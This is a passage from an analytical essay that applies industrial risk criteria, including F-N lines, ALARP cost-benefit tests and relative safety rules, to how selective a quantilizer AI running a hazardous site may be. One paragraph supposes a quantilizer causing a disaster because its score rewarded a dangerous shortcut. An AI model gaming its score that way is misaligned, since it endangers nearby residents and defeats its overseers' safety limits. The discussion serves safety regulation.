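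In 2001, HSE proposed a limit for single industrial sites, which it also traced to Canvey. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The earlier limit used the same frequency for a death toll ten times as large. The Canvey judgment concerned the risk to a whole community from several installations, so a stricter figure for one site is reasonable, although the original decision gives no basis for choosing a factor of ten in particular. HSE also said that its criteria apply directly only to major industrial installations and might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. The same caution applies to an AI system that runs a hospital or a power grid.

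Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, explain that HSE's guidance for its own staff, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extended the single point into a line on which the permitted frequency falls to a tenth when the number of deaths rises tenfold. (COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards.) The guidance also placed a lower line, the boundary of the broadly acceptable region, at a hundredth of the upper one. HSE has since withdrawn it. The earlier transport study had put its lower line at a thousandth of its upper one. Both lower lines allow an accident with one or more deaths once in 10,000 years, so only the upper limit changed between the two versions.

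Hong Kong is stricter. Its Planning Department publishes two lines for sites that store large quantities of hazardous material, with an ALARP region between them. The upper line runs from one death once in 1,000 years to 1,000 deaths once in a million years. It then drops vertically, so an accident that kills more than 1,000 people must be rarer than once in a billion years. Hung and Lee attribute this cut-off to the city's density and say it keeps hazardous sites away from crowded districts. They report that every such site now complies, after years of safety improvements in which several oil and explosives depots were moved.

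The Netherlands chose a steeper line with less legal force. *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a note by the Dutch safety specialists' network Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, explains that the country has an orientation value, rather than a hard legal limit, for "group risk", the chance that an accident kills ten or more people. Local authorities may exceed this value if they have reasons. For a fixed site, it is 1 in 100,000 a year for ten or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more.

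The Dutch government later concluded that officials and residents found F-N curves hard to relate to. A new law took effect on January 1, 2024 (Witteveen+Bos, *Environment and Planning Act*), and planners now work mainly with maps of "attention areas", where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. Some places still use the orientation value. The province of Zuid-Holland, for example, tells its municipalities to test large developments against it (*Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18*, 2024). A municipality may approve a plan that exceeds the value, but it must first consider other locations and safer designs, justify any measure it rejects, and describe the risk that remains.

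### What the slope means

Nearly all these lines have the form

F(N) = C / N^a.

C is the permitted frequency of accidents with one or more deaths, and a sets how quickly that frequency falls as the death toll rises. On logarithmic scales the line is straight, with a downward slope of a. With a slope of 1, the British point gives C = 0.01, because 0.01/50 is 1 in 5,000. Hong Kong's upper line has C = 0.001 and the same slope. The Dutch value has C = 0.001 and a slope of 2, and applies only from ten deaths upward.

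At a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that, for a single accident, frequency multiplied by deaths is the same anywhere on such a line. On the British line the product is always 0.01 deaths a year, whether the accident kills one person once a century or 1,000 people once in 100,000 years. Engineers therefore usually call a slope of 1 neutral about the size of accidents.

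At a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times as rare. The line then permits C/N expected deaths a year from accidents that kill N people, so accidents that kill 100 may contribute only a hundredth as much to the yearly toll as accidents that kill one. This gives each death in a 100-death accident 100 times the weight of a death on its own. Specialists call this extra weight scale aversion. HSE noted that the Canvey line made no adjustment for it.

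Making the line steeper while keeping it through the British point tightens the limit on accidents that kill more than 50 people but loosens it for smaller ones. With a slope of 2, C rises from 0.01 to 0.5, which allows a fatal accident every two years instead of every hundred. A regulator who wants to be stricter about disasters without relaxing the limit on smaller accidents has to lower C as well, as the Dutch did.

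### Deriving the multiplier

Let B(N) be the F-N curve for human operators and L(N) the criterion line. A quantilizer can raise the human curve by a factor of at most M, so the site is certain to stay on or below the line if

M × B(N) ≤ L(N) for every N.

Dividing by B(N) gives a separate ceiling on M for each number of deaths, and M has to respect all of them. So

largest permitted M = the smallest value of L(N) / B(N), over every N that human accidents can reach.

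When the curve is a staircase, the ratio of the line to the curve only needs checking at the right-hand end of each step, because the line falls along the step while the curve stays level. For the small site with four accidents, the British line is 2.5 times as high as the curve at two deaths, 2 times at ten, 4 times at 50 and 3.3 times at 300. The ratio is smallest at the ten-death fire, so M can be at most 2.

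Many F-N curves are roughly straight on logarithmic scales, so suppose the baseline is k/N^b up to some largest accident. Then

L(N) / B(N) = (C/k) × N^(b − a).

If a equals b, the two lines are parallel, and M is C/k for accidents of every size. If the baseline is steeper than the criterion (b > a), the ratio grows with N, and the smallest accidents set the limit at C/k. If the criterion is steeper (a > b), the ratio shrinks as N grows, and the largest accidents set the limit.

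When a exceeds b, M depends on the largest accident that human operators could cause. If a is 2 and b is 1, doubling the size of that accident halves M. Nobody has much data about the worst accident a site could have, so M would depend mainly on the least certain part of the baseline. If the baseline curve had no upper end, no M above zero would meet the limit, which is a serious problem for global catastrophes.

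### The standard case

The human baseline in the standard case is F(N) = 0.001/N up to 1,000 deaths. The British line is 0.01/N, which is ten times as high at every N, so M can be up to 10. A quantilizer that draws from the best-scoring tenth of human actions would just pass, with accidents that kill 50 or more people at most once in 5,000 years. HSE's published 50-death criterion also gives 10 when tested alone, so the result does not depend on the withdrawn guidance. This limit is slightly stricter than the British limit on individual risk, which allows an M of 13 for the most exposed resident.

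If the line through the same British point has a slope of 2, the ratio is 500/N. It falls from 500 for accidents with one or more deaths to 10 for 50 or more and 0.5 for 1,000 or more. M could then be no higher than 0.5, so the human operators already exceed the limit. Their accidents with 1,000 or more deaths happen once in a million years, but the limit is once in 2 million years.

| Criterion line | Permitted F(N) per year | Largest M | Deaths at which the line limits M |
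|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Canvey limit (500 deaths), slope 1 | 0.1/N | 100 | every N |
| British limit (50 deaths), slope 1 | 0.01/N | 10 | every N |
| British limit (50 deaths), slope 2 | 0.5/N² | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| British lower line | 0.0001/N | 0.1 | every N |
| Hong Kong upper line | 0.001/N | 1 | every N |
| Dutch orientation value | 0.001/N², from 10 deaths | 0.001 | 1,000 |

For the same site and the same human operators, the permitted M varies by a factor of 100,000 depending on which line is applied. Part of this spread arises because the lines mark different things. The British lower line is where regulators usually stop asking for improvements, while the Dutch value is where a local authority has to start explaining its decisions. But even the upper limits for a single site in Britain and Hong Kong differ by a factor of ten.

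Hong Kong's upper line coincides with the human baseline, so it permits an AI to imitate the operators but not to be any more selective. Its vertical cut-off adds no restriction if it covers only accidents with more than 1,000 deaths, because the operators never cause them. If it also covered accidents with exactly 1,000 deaths, the permitted M would fall from 1 to 0.001. Such an abrupt cut-off makes M very sensitive to an analyst's estimate of the worst case.

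O'Donnell reports that HSE estimated societal risk around Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites and found that about 50 exceeded its limit. This limit therefore affects some real sites, whereas the upper limits on individual risk rarely do. Some of the 50 may be safer than estimated, because HSE has to assume that each site holds all the dangerous material it may store. A quantilizer with an M of 10 could take the standard site from well below the limit to a level of risk that, by HSE's estimates, only about one in 28 of Britain's major hazard sites exceeds.

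### Why criterion lines can give inconsistent answers

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that criterion lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) sets out the mathematics. The largest ratio of a site's curve to the criterion line, across all N, measures how intolerable the site is, and a site fails if this ratio is above 1. The permitted M is the reciprocal of this ratio. A regulator who prefers the site with the smallest ratio is following a minimax rule, which compares options only by their worst feature.

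The conclusions can be unreasonable because the rule depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. For example, the British line, with C = 0.01 and a slope of 1, limits accidents that kill ten or more people to a frequency of 0.001 a year. A plant fails if its only possible accident kills exactly ten people and has a frequency of 0.0011 a year, which gives an expected toll of 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant has accidents of every size, and its curve follows the line exactly up to 1,000 deaths. It passes, although its expected toll is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 deaths a year, nearly seven times as high.

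The example also weakens the claim that a slope of 1 is neutral about size. The slope is neutral between two plants that each have a single kind of accident, but a plant with many kinds can use the full allowance at every size, while a plant with one kind can use it at only one size.

The small site with four accidents shows how the rule can encourage operators to make the wrong improvement. Eliminating the toxic cloud would prevent 24% of the site's expected deaths and its only accident with more than 50 victims. But it would raise the permitted M only from 2 to 2.04, because the ten-death fire would still be close to the line. An operator who wanted a larger M would therefore spend money on reducing the fire risk instead.

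A criterion line can give inconsistent results when systems are combined. Two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable as a pair, and the same goes for intolerable systems. In Evans and Høj's example, the line allows accidents that kill N or more people a frequency of 1/N a year. One system kills ten people with a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other kills 100 with a frequency of 0.01, so both are exactly on the line. The pair should get the sum of the two allowances, 2/N. Its frequency of accidents that kill ten or more people is 0.11 a year, against an allowance of 0.2. For 100 or more deaths, the frequency is 0.01 and the allowance is 0.02. The pair uses at most 55% of its allowance, so it seems much safer than either system alone.

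This leaves room for abuse. If both frequencies were 50% higher, each system would fail by a wide margin, but the pair would still pass because its frequency at ten deaths would be 0.165 against an allowance of 0.2. Two operators with intolerable sites could therefore merge and have the combined sites judged tolerable without changing anything at either one.

Refusing to add the allowances creates the opposite incentive. If a merged company gets only one line of 1/N, two systems that passed separately will fail when assessed together, and a company with a dangerous site can pass by splitting it up. HSE tries to prevent this by treating all the chemical units that a company controls within one site boundary, or an entire pipeline, as one activity.

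For an AI system, the right unit is harder to define. Suppose the same quantilizer runs two identical copies of the standard site. If each is a separate activity, M can be 10 at both. If the regulator treats the pair as one activity with one line, the baseline doubles and M falls to 5. With 100 sites treated as one activity, M would be 0.1. The committee in the transport study faced a similar problem when it tried to move from single ports to Britain as a whole. According to HSE, it multiplied the risk per tonne at Canvey by the national tonnage of dangerous goods to get a "national scrutiny level", then could not agree whether a risk above that level was intolerable.

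### Minimizing average harm

Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing expected disutility, which is the average harm from accidents. The regulator assigns a badness u(N) to an accident with exactly N deaths, multiplies it by the frequency of such accidents, and adds up the results for all values of N. If u(N) = N, the total is expected deaths per year. Someone who thinks large accidents deserve extra weight can choose a function that grows faster, such as N². The totals for separate sites add up to the total for the group, so merging or splitting sites makes no difference as long as their allowances add up too.

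The rule fits a quantilizer well because disutility is never negative, so the guarantee covers it. The largest permitted M is the regulator's limit divided by the human total. The difficulty is in choosing the limit, since the rule covers how to add up harm but not how much to tolerate. Two readings of the same British criterion give different limits. One is the expected toll at a site whose only accident kills exactly 50 people once in 5,000 years. This is 0.01 deaths a year, which gives an M of 1.3 against the standard baseline of 0.0075. The other is the expected toll at a site that follows the whole British line up to 1,000 deaths, which is 0.075 deaths a year and gives an M of 10.

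Giving large accidents extra weight changes M again. With u(N) = N², the weighted total is about 2 a year for the human baseline in the standard case and 0.5 for the 50-death accident at the British limit, so M would be 0.25. Accidents with 100 or more deaths would make up about 95% of the human total, compared with 44% of expected deaths, so M would depend mostly on events that the operators cause once in 100,000 years.

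HSE gave a more general reason for caution in 2001, noting that adding up different outcomes may require weighting a child's death against an elderly person's, or deciding how much weight to give a death from a dreaded cause such as cancer. There were no generally agreed values for these weights. A criterion line avoids some of them by counting every death equally, but it leaves out serious injuries, illness and damage to the environment.

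### Lines as a first test

Defenders of criterion lines usually present them as a way to find the cases that need attention. HSE admitted in 2001 that the method has drawbacks but called it helpful, if used sensibly, when little else is available. O'Donnell describes a plan to plot each site's curve against three lines, which divide the graph into four bands. A curve far above the top line would lead to firm advice against new building nearby. Closer cases would get a more detailed assessment, which could take account of jobs and other benefits. A planner can also see from the curve whether frequent small accidents or rare large ones contribute most to the expected death toll, which a single total does not show.

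This is a fair defense of F-N curves but a weaker defense of treating a line as the final test. The inconsistency does little harm if someone looks at the whole curve before deciding. It does more harm if operators can get permission by staying just below the line, because they will then shape their sites to fit it.

The objection matters less when choosing M for a single site. The ceiling on every kind of accident rises with M, so a smaller M is safer under both rules, which differ only in the largest M they allow. The problem becomes serious when someone uses the permitted M to compare sites. The British line would also allow an M of 10 at a plant whose only accident kills ten people once in 10,000 years. At that M, the plant's expected toll could reach 0.01 deaths a year, compared with 0.075 at the standard site. An operator deciding where to install a quantilizer should compare those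 tolls, since the permitted M is the same at both sites.

### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

The argument against scale aversion is that each victim loses as much whether one person dies or a thousand do. A steep line can also lead to more deaths. If the line has a slope of 2 and passes through the British point, a regulator who applied it strictly would reject a plant that kills 1,000 people once in a million years, or 0.001 people a year on average. The regulator would accept a plant that kills one person every two years, or 0.5 a year on average, which is 500 times as many.

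Those who favor extra weight reply that a disaster does harm beyond its death toll. The Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving describes Dutch group risk as a measure of social disruption. HSE said that a nuclear accident could make people lose confidence in the government and demand an end to all uses of nuclear technology, and that such effects are difficult or impossible to identify fully, let alone put a value on. The advisers on the transport study kept Canvey's slope of 1, although Williamson notes that some people wanted an additional factor for aversion, particularly for explosives.

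Evidence about public attitudes gives only limited support to a steeper line. O'Donnell summarizes a literature review that found little evidence that society is averse to accidents merely because they kill many people. People do react more strongly to dreaded kinds of accident, to accidents for which a company or government may be to blame, and to accidents that suggest more will follow. A second review, for HSE, found some support for considering scale aversion in the overall decision, but most opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk. Both reviews weaken the argument that a slope of 2 simply reflects public preferences, though they cannot show what those preferences ought to be.

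The point about warnings may apply strongly to AI. If a quantilizer causes a disaster because its score rewarded a dangerous shortcut, every other site that uses the same score has the same problem, whereas a pipe that bursts because of a local fault may mean little danger at other plants. But the risk at other sites depends on how many share the system, and an accident with three deaths could reveal the fault as clearly as one with 300. It is better to estimate that risk directly than to assume that it grows with the square of the death toll.

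Social disruption is harder to count directly, so a slope slightly above 1 may be a reasonable substitute for counting it. Even a small change in slope has a large effect in the standard case, where the worst accident is 20 times the size of the one in the British criterion. If the line still passes through 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year, raising the slope from 1 to 1.1 lowers the permitted M from 10 to 7.4. A slope of 1.5 lowers it to 2.2, and above about 1.77 even the human operators exceed the limit.

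## Reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable

The British criterion line allows the standard site an M of 10, but the ALARP duty would require a British operator to keep lowering M until a further reduction cost grossly more than it was worth. The M permitted under ALARP depends on how useful a more selective system would be, while the M permitted by a limit on risk does not.

### The legal test

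The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 decision of the English Court of Appeal. A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the mine's owner argued that preventing the accident had not been reasonably practicable. The court held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". An owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and has a defense only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. Parliament used a similar phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 but, as the safety magazine SHP points out, did not define it. HSE's guide for its own staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, still takes its test from the 1949 judgment.

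The test favors safety because HSE presumes that the operator will adopt a measure unless the operator shows that its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An operator can't refuse a measure just because it costs somewhat more than it is worth.

HSE gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The second example depends on how likely the explosion is. Suppose each death is valued at £2 million and the measure works for 30 years. If the explosion would otherwise happen once in 10,000 years, preventing it is worth about £900,000. The £1 million cost is only slightly more than that, not grossly disproportionate, so the operator should spend it. If the explosion would happen once in a million years, preventing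 it is worth £9,000, and the operator could refuse.

An operator whose risk is within the limits must still show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In its withdrawn guidance for major hazard sites, HSE told operators in the tolerable region to answer two questions, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" An operator running a quantilizer with M above 1 can always reduce the risk by raising q, so the dispute is always about the second question.

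### The formula and the value of preventing a death

An operator may refuse a safety measure if

cost of the measure / value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor.

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated among pipeline operators, gives the rule in this form. When death is the only harm, the left-hand side equals the cost of preventing one death divided by the value of preventing one death.

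HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost of a fatal workplace injury at £2.264 million in 2025 prices. About £1.694 million of this is for the loss of life itself, and the rest covers lost output, health care, legal work and similar costs. The figure is an average for use in policy, not a price for a particular person's life. At £2 million per death, removing a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying is worth £20 per person.

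The disproportion factor is harder to determine. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis say that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a disproportion gross, and that HSE has no algorithm for it. Its nuclear inspectors started from figures that HSE had submitted to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

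HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a note for inspectors of major hazard sites, sets the factor according to the three regions of risk. The factor is at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level, and at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Inspectors use their judgment between the two. Because the factor rises with risk, it gives priority to the people who already bear the most risk. Removing a 1 in a million chance of death justifies spending up to ten times its calculated value for someone at the limit, but perhaps only one or two times that value for someone far below it.

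Economists have long found this awkward. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* describes the conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a safety measure only if its benefits at least equal its cost. With a factor of 10, an operator may have to spend £20 million to prevent one death, when the same money could prevent ten deaths elsewhere at £2 million each. One reply is that the operator can rarely spend the money on strangers' safety instead. Another is that the people at risk from its site have a claim on it that those strangers lack. The first reply fails if the regulator is setting rules for a whole economy.

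### Choosing q in the standard case

For a quantilizer, the cost of safety is mostly lost performance. Suppose that each halving of q adds £100,000 a year to the value of the system's work at the standard site, and that each death counts as a loss of £2 million. The human operators cause 0.0075 expected deaths a year, so the worst-case harm under the quantilizer costs

0.0075 × M × £2 million = £15,000 × M a year.

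The operator starts at M = 64, which means drawing from the best-scoring 1.6% of human actions, and considers halving M repeatedly. Each halving gives up £100,000 a year.

| Reduction in M | Worst-case harm prevented per year | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 64 to 32 | £480,000 | 0.2 |
| 32 to 16 | £240,000 | 0.4 |
| 16 to 8 | £120,000 | 0.8 |
| 8 to 4 | £60,000 | 1.7 |
| 4 to 2 | £30,000 | 3.3 |
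| 2 to 1 | £15,000 | 6.7 |

The operator stops reducing M when the ratio for the next reduction exceeds the disproportion factor. With a factor of 1, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it stops at M = 8. With a factor of 3, it stops at M = 4, where the quantilizer draws from the best quarter of human actions. With a factor of 10, it has to make every reduction in the table, down to M = 1, which is pure imitation. The last reduction costs about £13 million for each death prevented.

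If the operator can choose any M instead of only halving, the answers change slightly. The value of selectivity is £100,000 × log₂ M, so a small reduction in M costs about £144,000/M per unit of M. The operator stops when this equals the disproportion factor times £15,000, which gives

M ≈ 9.6 / disproportion factor.

A factor of 3 then allows an M of 3.2, and a factor of 10 again leads to M = 1.

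A fixed factor is only an approximation, because lowering M also lowers the risk on which the factor depends. At M = 13, the most exposed resident is at the public limit, so the factor should be at least 10. At M = 1, that resident's risk is 7.5 in a million, much closer to the broadly acceptable boundary. HSE does not specify how the factor falls in between. Suppose it falls from 10 at the limit to 1 at the broadly acceptable boundary, either in a straight line or in proportion to the square root of the risk. In both cases, the operator has to lower M from 4 to 2 but may refuse to lower it from 2 to 1. An M of 2 is therefore a reasonable single answer for the standard case, much lower than the 10 that the criterion line allows.

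The result is sensitive to the inputs. With HSE's current figure of £2.264 million instead of £2 million, the ratio for the step from 4 to 2 falls to 2.9, and a fixed factor of 3 leads to M = 2 instead of 4. The baseline accident rate matters more, since HSE warns that estimates of how often accidents happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. With a factor of 1, the formula gives M = 9.6, but it would give about 1 if the true rate were ten times higher and 96 if it were ten times lower. HSE therefore expects operators to test how their conclusions change with their assumptions, especially when they use the analysis to reject a safety measure.

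The reduction required also depends on how the operator groups the steps. With a factor of 1, an operator at M = 16 has to halve it to 8. But if the operator presents only one alternative, a jump from 16 to 1, the cost is £400,000 and the benefit is £225,000, so the operator could refuse and stay at 16. Grouping can also make the operator do more. HSE tells inspectors to compare every option with the same starting case, and the jump from 16 to 1 costs only 1.8 times its benefit. With a factor of 3, the operator would therefore have to go all the way to M = 1, even though the last two halvings each cost more than three times their benefit. Judging each reduction separately is better because it shows what the last bit of safety costs.

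### Worst-case harm and cheaper precautions

The table uses the ceiling on harm, and actual harm may be much lower. If harmful actions score no better than harmless ones, each step down in M gives up £100,000 without reducing harm. In its note on major hazard sites, HSE expects "cautious best estimates", which fall somewhere between the ceiling and an optimistic guess.

Using both the ceiling and a large disproportion factor therefore counts some of the same caution twice. If actual harm is half the ceiling, a factor of 3 applied to the ceiling equals a factor of 6 applied to actual harm. An operator with good evidence about which actions score well could reasonably ask for a smaller factor or a lower estimate of harm. Without that evidence, HSE's approach supports using the ceiling, because inspectors apply the precautionary principle when serious harm is plausible and the analysis is too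 uncertain to rule out a precaution with confidence.

Raising q is also a blunt way to reduce risk, because it makes the system less selective about everything it does. The operator may do better to filter out of the base distribution actions it already knows are dangerous, such as disabling an alarm. Suppose a filter removes half of the harm in the human distribution and costs £20,000 a year. At M = 8, it prevents up to £60,000 of harm a year, as much as halving M would, at a fifth of the cost. With a disproportion factor of 3, an operator choosing its settings from scratch would install the filter and stop at M = 8 instead of M = 4. The ceiling on harm is £60,000 a year either way, but the operator is £80,000 a year better off with the filter.

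The quantilizer's guarantee covers unrecognized dangers as well as the recognized ones that a filter can remove. The two are therefore not fully interchangeable, even when they reduce the calculated harm equally. A filter that blocks many harmless actions also makes the remaining actions more likely, including any dangerous ones it missed. Removing 1% of the distribution has almost no effect on their probabilities, but removing half doubles them.

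HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year, but effectively discounts health and safety benefits at only 1.5%, because people value safety more as they grow richer. If a filter prevents £30,000 of harm a year for 20 years, those benefits are worth about £515,000 today at the lower rate and £426,000 at the higher one. If the filter has a one-off cost of £500,000, its benefits exceed its cost only at the lower rate.

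### Whether lost performance is a cost

The calculation treats the value of the system's work as part of the sacrifice. If only actual spending counted, no reduction in M would be disproportionate, because raising q needs no new equipment and, with best-of-n sampling, even saves computing power. ALARP would then lead to M = 1 at every site, however useful the system was.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) explains why negligence law takes lost usefulness into account. Courts in common-law countries consider how likely and severe the harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how much the precaution would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of 5 kilometers an hour would prevent many deaths at little direct expense, but it would defeat the purpose of driving. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, whose purpose is to do better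 than people.

But an operator can exaggerate a lost benefit much more easily than the price of a valve. If it claimed that each halving of q was worth £1 million a year instead of £100,000, a disproportion factor of 3 would let it stop at M = 32. The limits on individual and societal risk would still hold M to about 10, which is a good reason to keep them alongside ALARP. An inspector could also ask for evidence of the claimed benefit, since more selection sometimes improves the score without improving the work.

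It also matters whose benefits the regulator counts. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) notes that the ONR cannot currently weigh the wider social benefits of nuclear power in its decisions, and promises legislation to let it consider climate, national security and economic growth. If an AI regulator had similar powers, a developer could add national competitiveness or future medical discoveries to the value of a small q. These benefits may be real, but they have no obvious upper limit and are harder to check than a site's own output.

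### Arguing backward from existing safeguards

Safety specialists worry about operators who use ALARP in reverse, to justify removing a safeguard because it costs more than it is worth. Suppose an operator runs the standard site at M = 4 and then installs the filter described above. Going back up to M = 8 would add £100,000 of value and at most £30,000 of harm. The added value is more than three times the added harm, so with a factor of 3 it counts as grossly disproportionate, and the arithmetic supports the change.

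HSE's note describes relaxation as exceptional, for example when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, or when the number of people exposed falls sharply. Its guide for staff is somewhat more permissive. Under it, HSE lets an operator drop a self-imposed standard if the remaining precautions still meet good practice. The operator of a quantilizer could present almost any increase in M as dropping such a standard. A regulator would therefore have to write the approved M into the site's permission if it wanted later increases to face the stricter test.

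A more basic difficulty is that human operators are already a safeguard. HSE says that a company departing from recognized good practice must show that its alternative controls the risk at least as well, and that it cannot use cost-benefit analysis to undermine good practice. If having trained people make the site's decisions counts as good practice, an AI replacement that causes more harm than they do fails this test, whatever its benefits. The company could still use an M above 1 if it first made the base distribution safer. For example, if a filter removes half of the human harm, an M of 2 keeps the ceiling at the original human level.

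The operator could answer that AI control is a new technology with no established good practice. HSE accepts that such cases may have to be decided from first principles, and the calculation in the table then applies. This answer is more convincing for a plant designed around an AI system than for an old site where people have done the job for decades. For the old site, "at least as safe as the people it replaces" seems the more natural reading of HSE's rules.

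### Who benefits and who does the calculation

The calculation adds up money without regard to who receives it. At M = 8 instead of M = 1, the standard site's operator and its customers gain £300,000 a year. The 10,000 residents bear up to £105,000 of extra expected harm, or about £10 each on average and £105 for the most exposed. ALARP doesn't require the operator to pay them anything. The rising disproportion factor partly protects the people most at risk, but a neighbor who gets nothing from the site may fairly object that the comparison counts someone else's profit as a reason to endanger them.

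The operator also does the calculation first, and the regulator then checks it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino observe that commercial AI providers have an interest in resolving uncertainties in whatever way lowers their costs. They want regulators with political legitimacy to guide these judgments, with input from the people affected. In the standard case, outsiders would need to see at least the estimated harm in the base distribution and the measured value of a smaller q, because these largely determine the answer.

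Operators sometimes err toward too much safety. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes nuclear companies that overcomplicate their designs to avoid challenges from regulators, and that often lack sharp financial incentives to control costs. AI developers competing to release products are under the opposite pressure, so the same rule could make nuclear companies too cautious and AI developers not cautious enough.

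### Whether the disproportion should be gross

British lawyers disagree about whether the law requires gross disproportion. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a judgment in *Baker v Quantum*, a 2011 Supreme Court case, that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on wording that only requires an employer to do what is reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted new rules to replace "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk. In March 2026, the UK government chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and planned to do so by the end of the year. Wangmo reports that a September assessment found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations.

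In the standard case, a test of simple proportion would mean a factor of about 1 and an M of 8. A legal definition that set the factor at 3 would halve M.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Taskforce also complained that ALARP sometimes works as a ratchet, forcing risks ever lower. HSE lists as a common fallacy the belief that ALARP means continually raising standards, so the complaint is more about how ALARP is applied than about the principle itself. Campaigners dispute even the complaint about its application, and Stop Sizewell C's *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) argued that British nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate.

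The United States may go further. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which obliges companies to go below the legal dose limits where they can. One radiation health physicist told Brumfiel that the idea was fair but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that people disagree about what is reasonable. Without such a duty, a company may operate up to the limit. For the standard case, a similar change in Britain would allow an M of 10 even if reducing it to 4 would cost the operator almost nothing.

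### "As far as possible" in European AI law

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act used stricter language than ALARP. It would have required providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino trace the phrase to European rules on medical devices. Those rules define it as reducing risk without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, a qualification that the AI proposal left out.

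They also describe what happened when the Commission insisted on reading "as far as possible" literally for medical devices. In 2010, it objected to an international standard that had treated the phrase much like ALARP, and a revised standard then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices reported that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Because the rule seemed to exclude cost, companies hid calculations that regulators could otherwise have checked.

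The Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and the remaining risk must still be "judged to be acceptable". It covers only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably mitigate. The feasibility phrase came from the European Parliament's amendments, but the Act leaves out the Parliament's requirement that acceptability be "reasonably" judged. Read literally, the new wording has the same consequence for a quantilizer as the old one, because raising q to 1 is always technically feasible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that the phrase would need interpreting in light of the Act's other references to reasonableness. They suggested ALARP as a compromise, and it at least provides a stopping point that an outsider can check.

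### ALARP in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI developers should write safety cases as established industries do, covering a system's whole life instead of just its release. It recommends ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to address a problem with defining risk as probability multiplied by severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely severe, any chance of it is an infinite risk. Under ALARP, it argues, a developer could still release a system once further measures to reduce risk would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

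This does not solve the arithmetical problem. The benefit in the ALARP comparison is also probability multiplied by severity, so if the severity is infinite, any precaution that lowers the probability has an infinite benefit, and no cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer therefore has to put a finite value on the catastrophe first. At £2 million for each of 8 billion people, lowering the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion is worth £16 million a year. The developer can then compare that benefit with the precaution's cost, but only if someone can detect a change in probability that small.

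The proposal works better as a procedure. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record the risks they could not remove, the steps they took to reduce them, and who accepted the remaining risk. For a quantilizer, the record would list the values of q that the developer considered, the performance lost at each value, the filters it tried, and why it did not reduce the risk further.

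## Rules that tie new risk to an existing level of risk

ALARP requires an operator to put a price on lives and lost performance, but a relative criterion does not, because it bases the permitted risk on an existing risk. That makes it the closest thing in safety regulation to a harm multiplier. French rail engineers compare a new system with the one it replaces, a German rule starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, and American nuclear regulators start from the risk of dying in other kinds of accident. In the standard case, these comparisons allow an M of 1, about 13 and about 0.67, respectively.

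### At least as safe as the old system

The French rule is called GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall". French law now calls it GAME, "at least equivalent overall", and a 2017 decree applies it to metros, trams and similar systems. Under the decree, the overall safety of a new or modified system, for passengers, staff and third parties, must at least equal the existing level or that of comparable systems. Designers must also consider operating experience and advances in good practice. The official guide is *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

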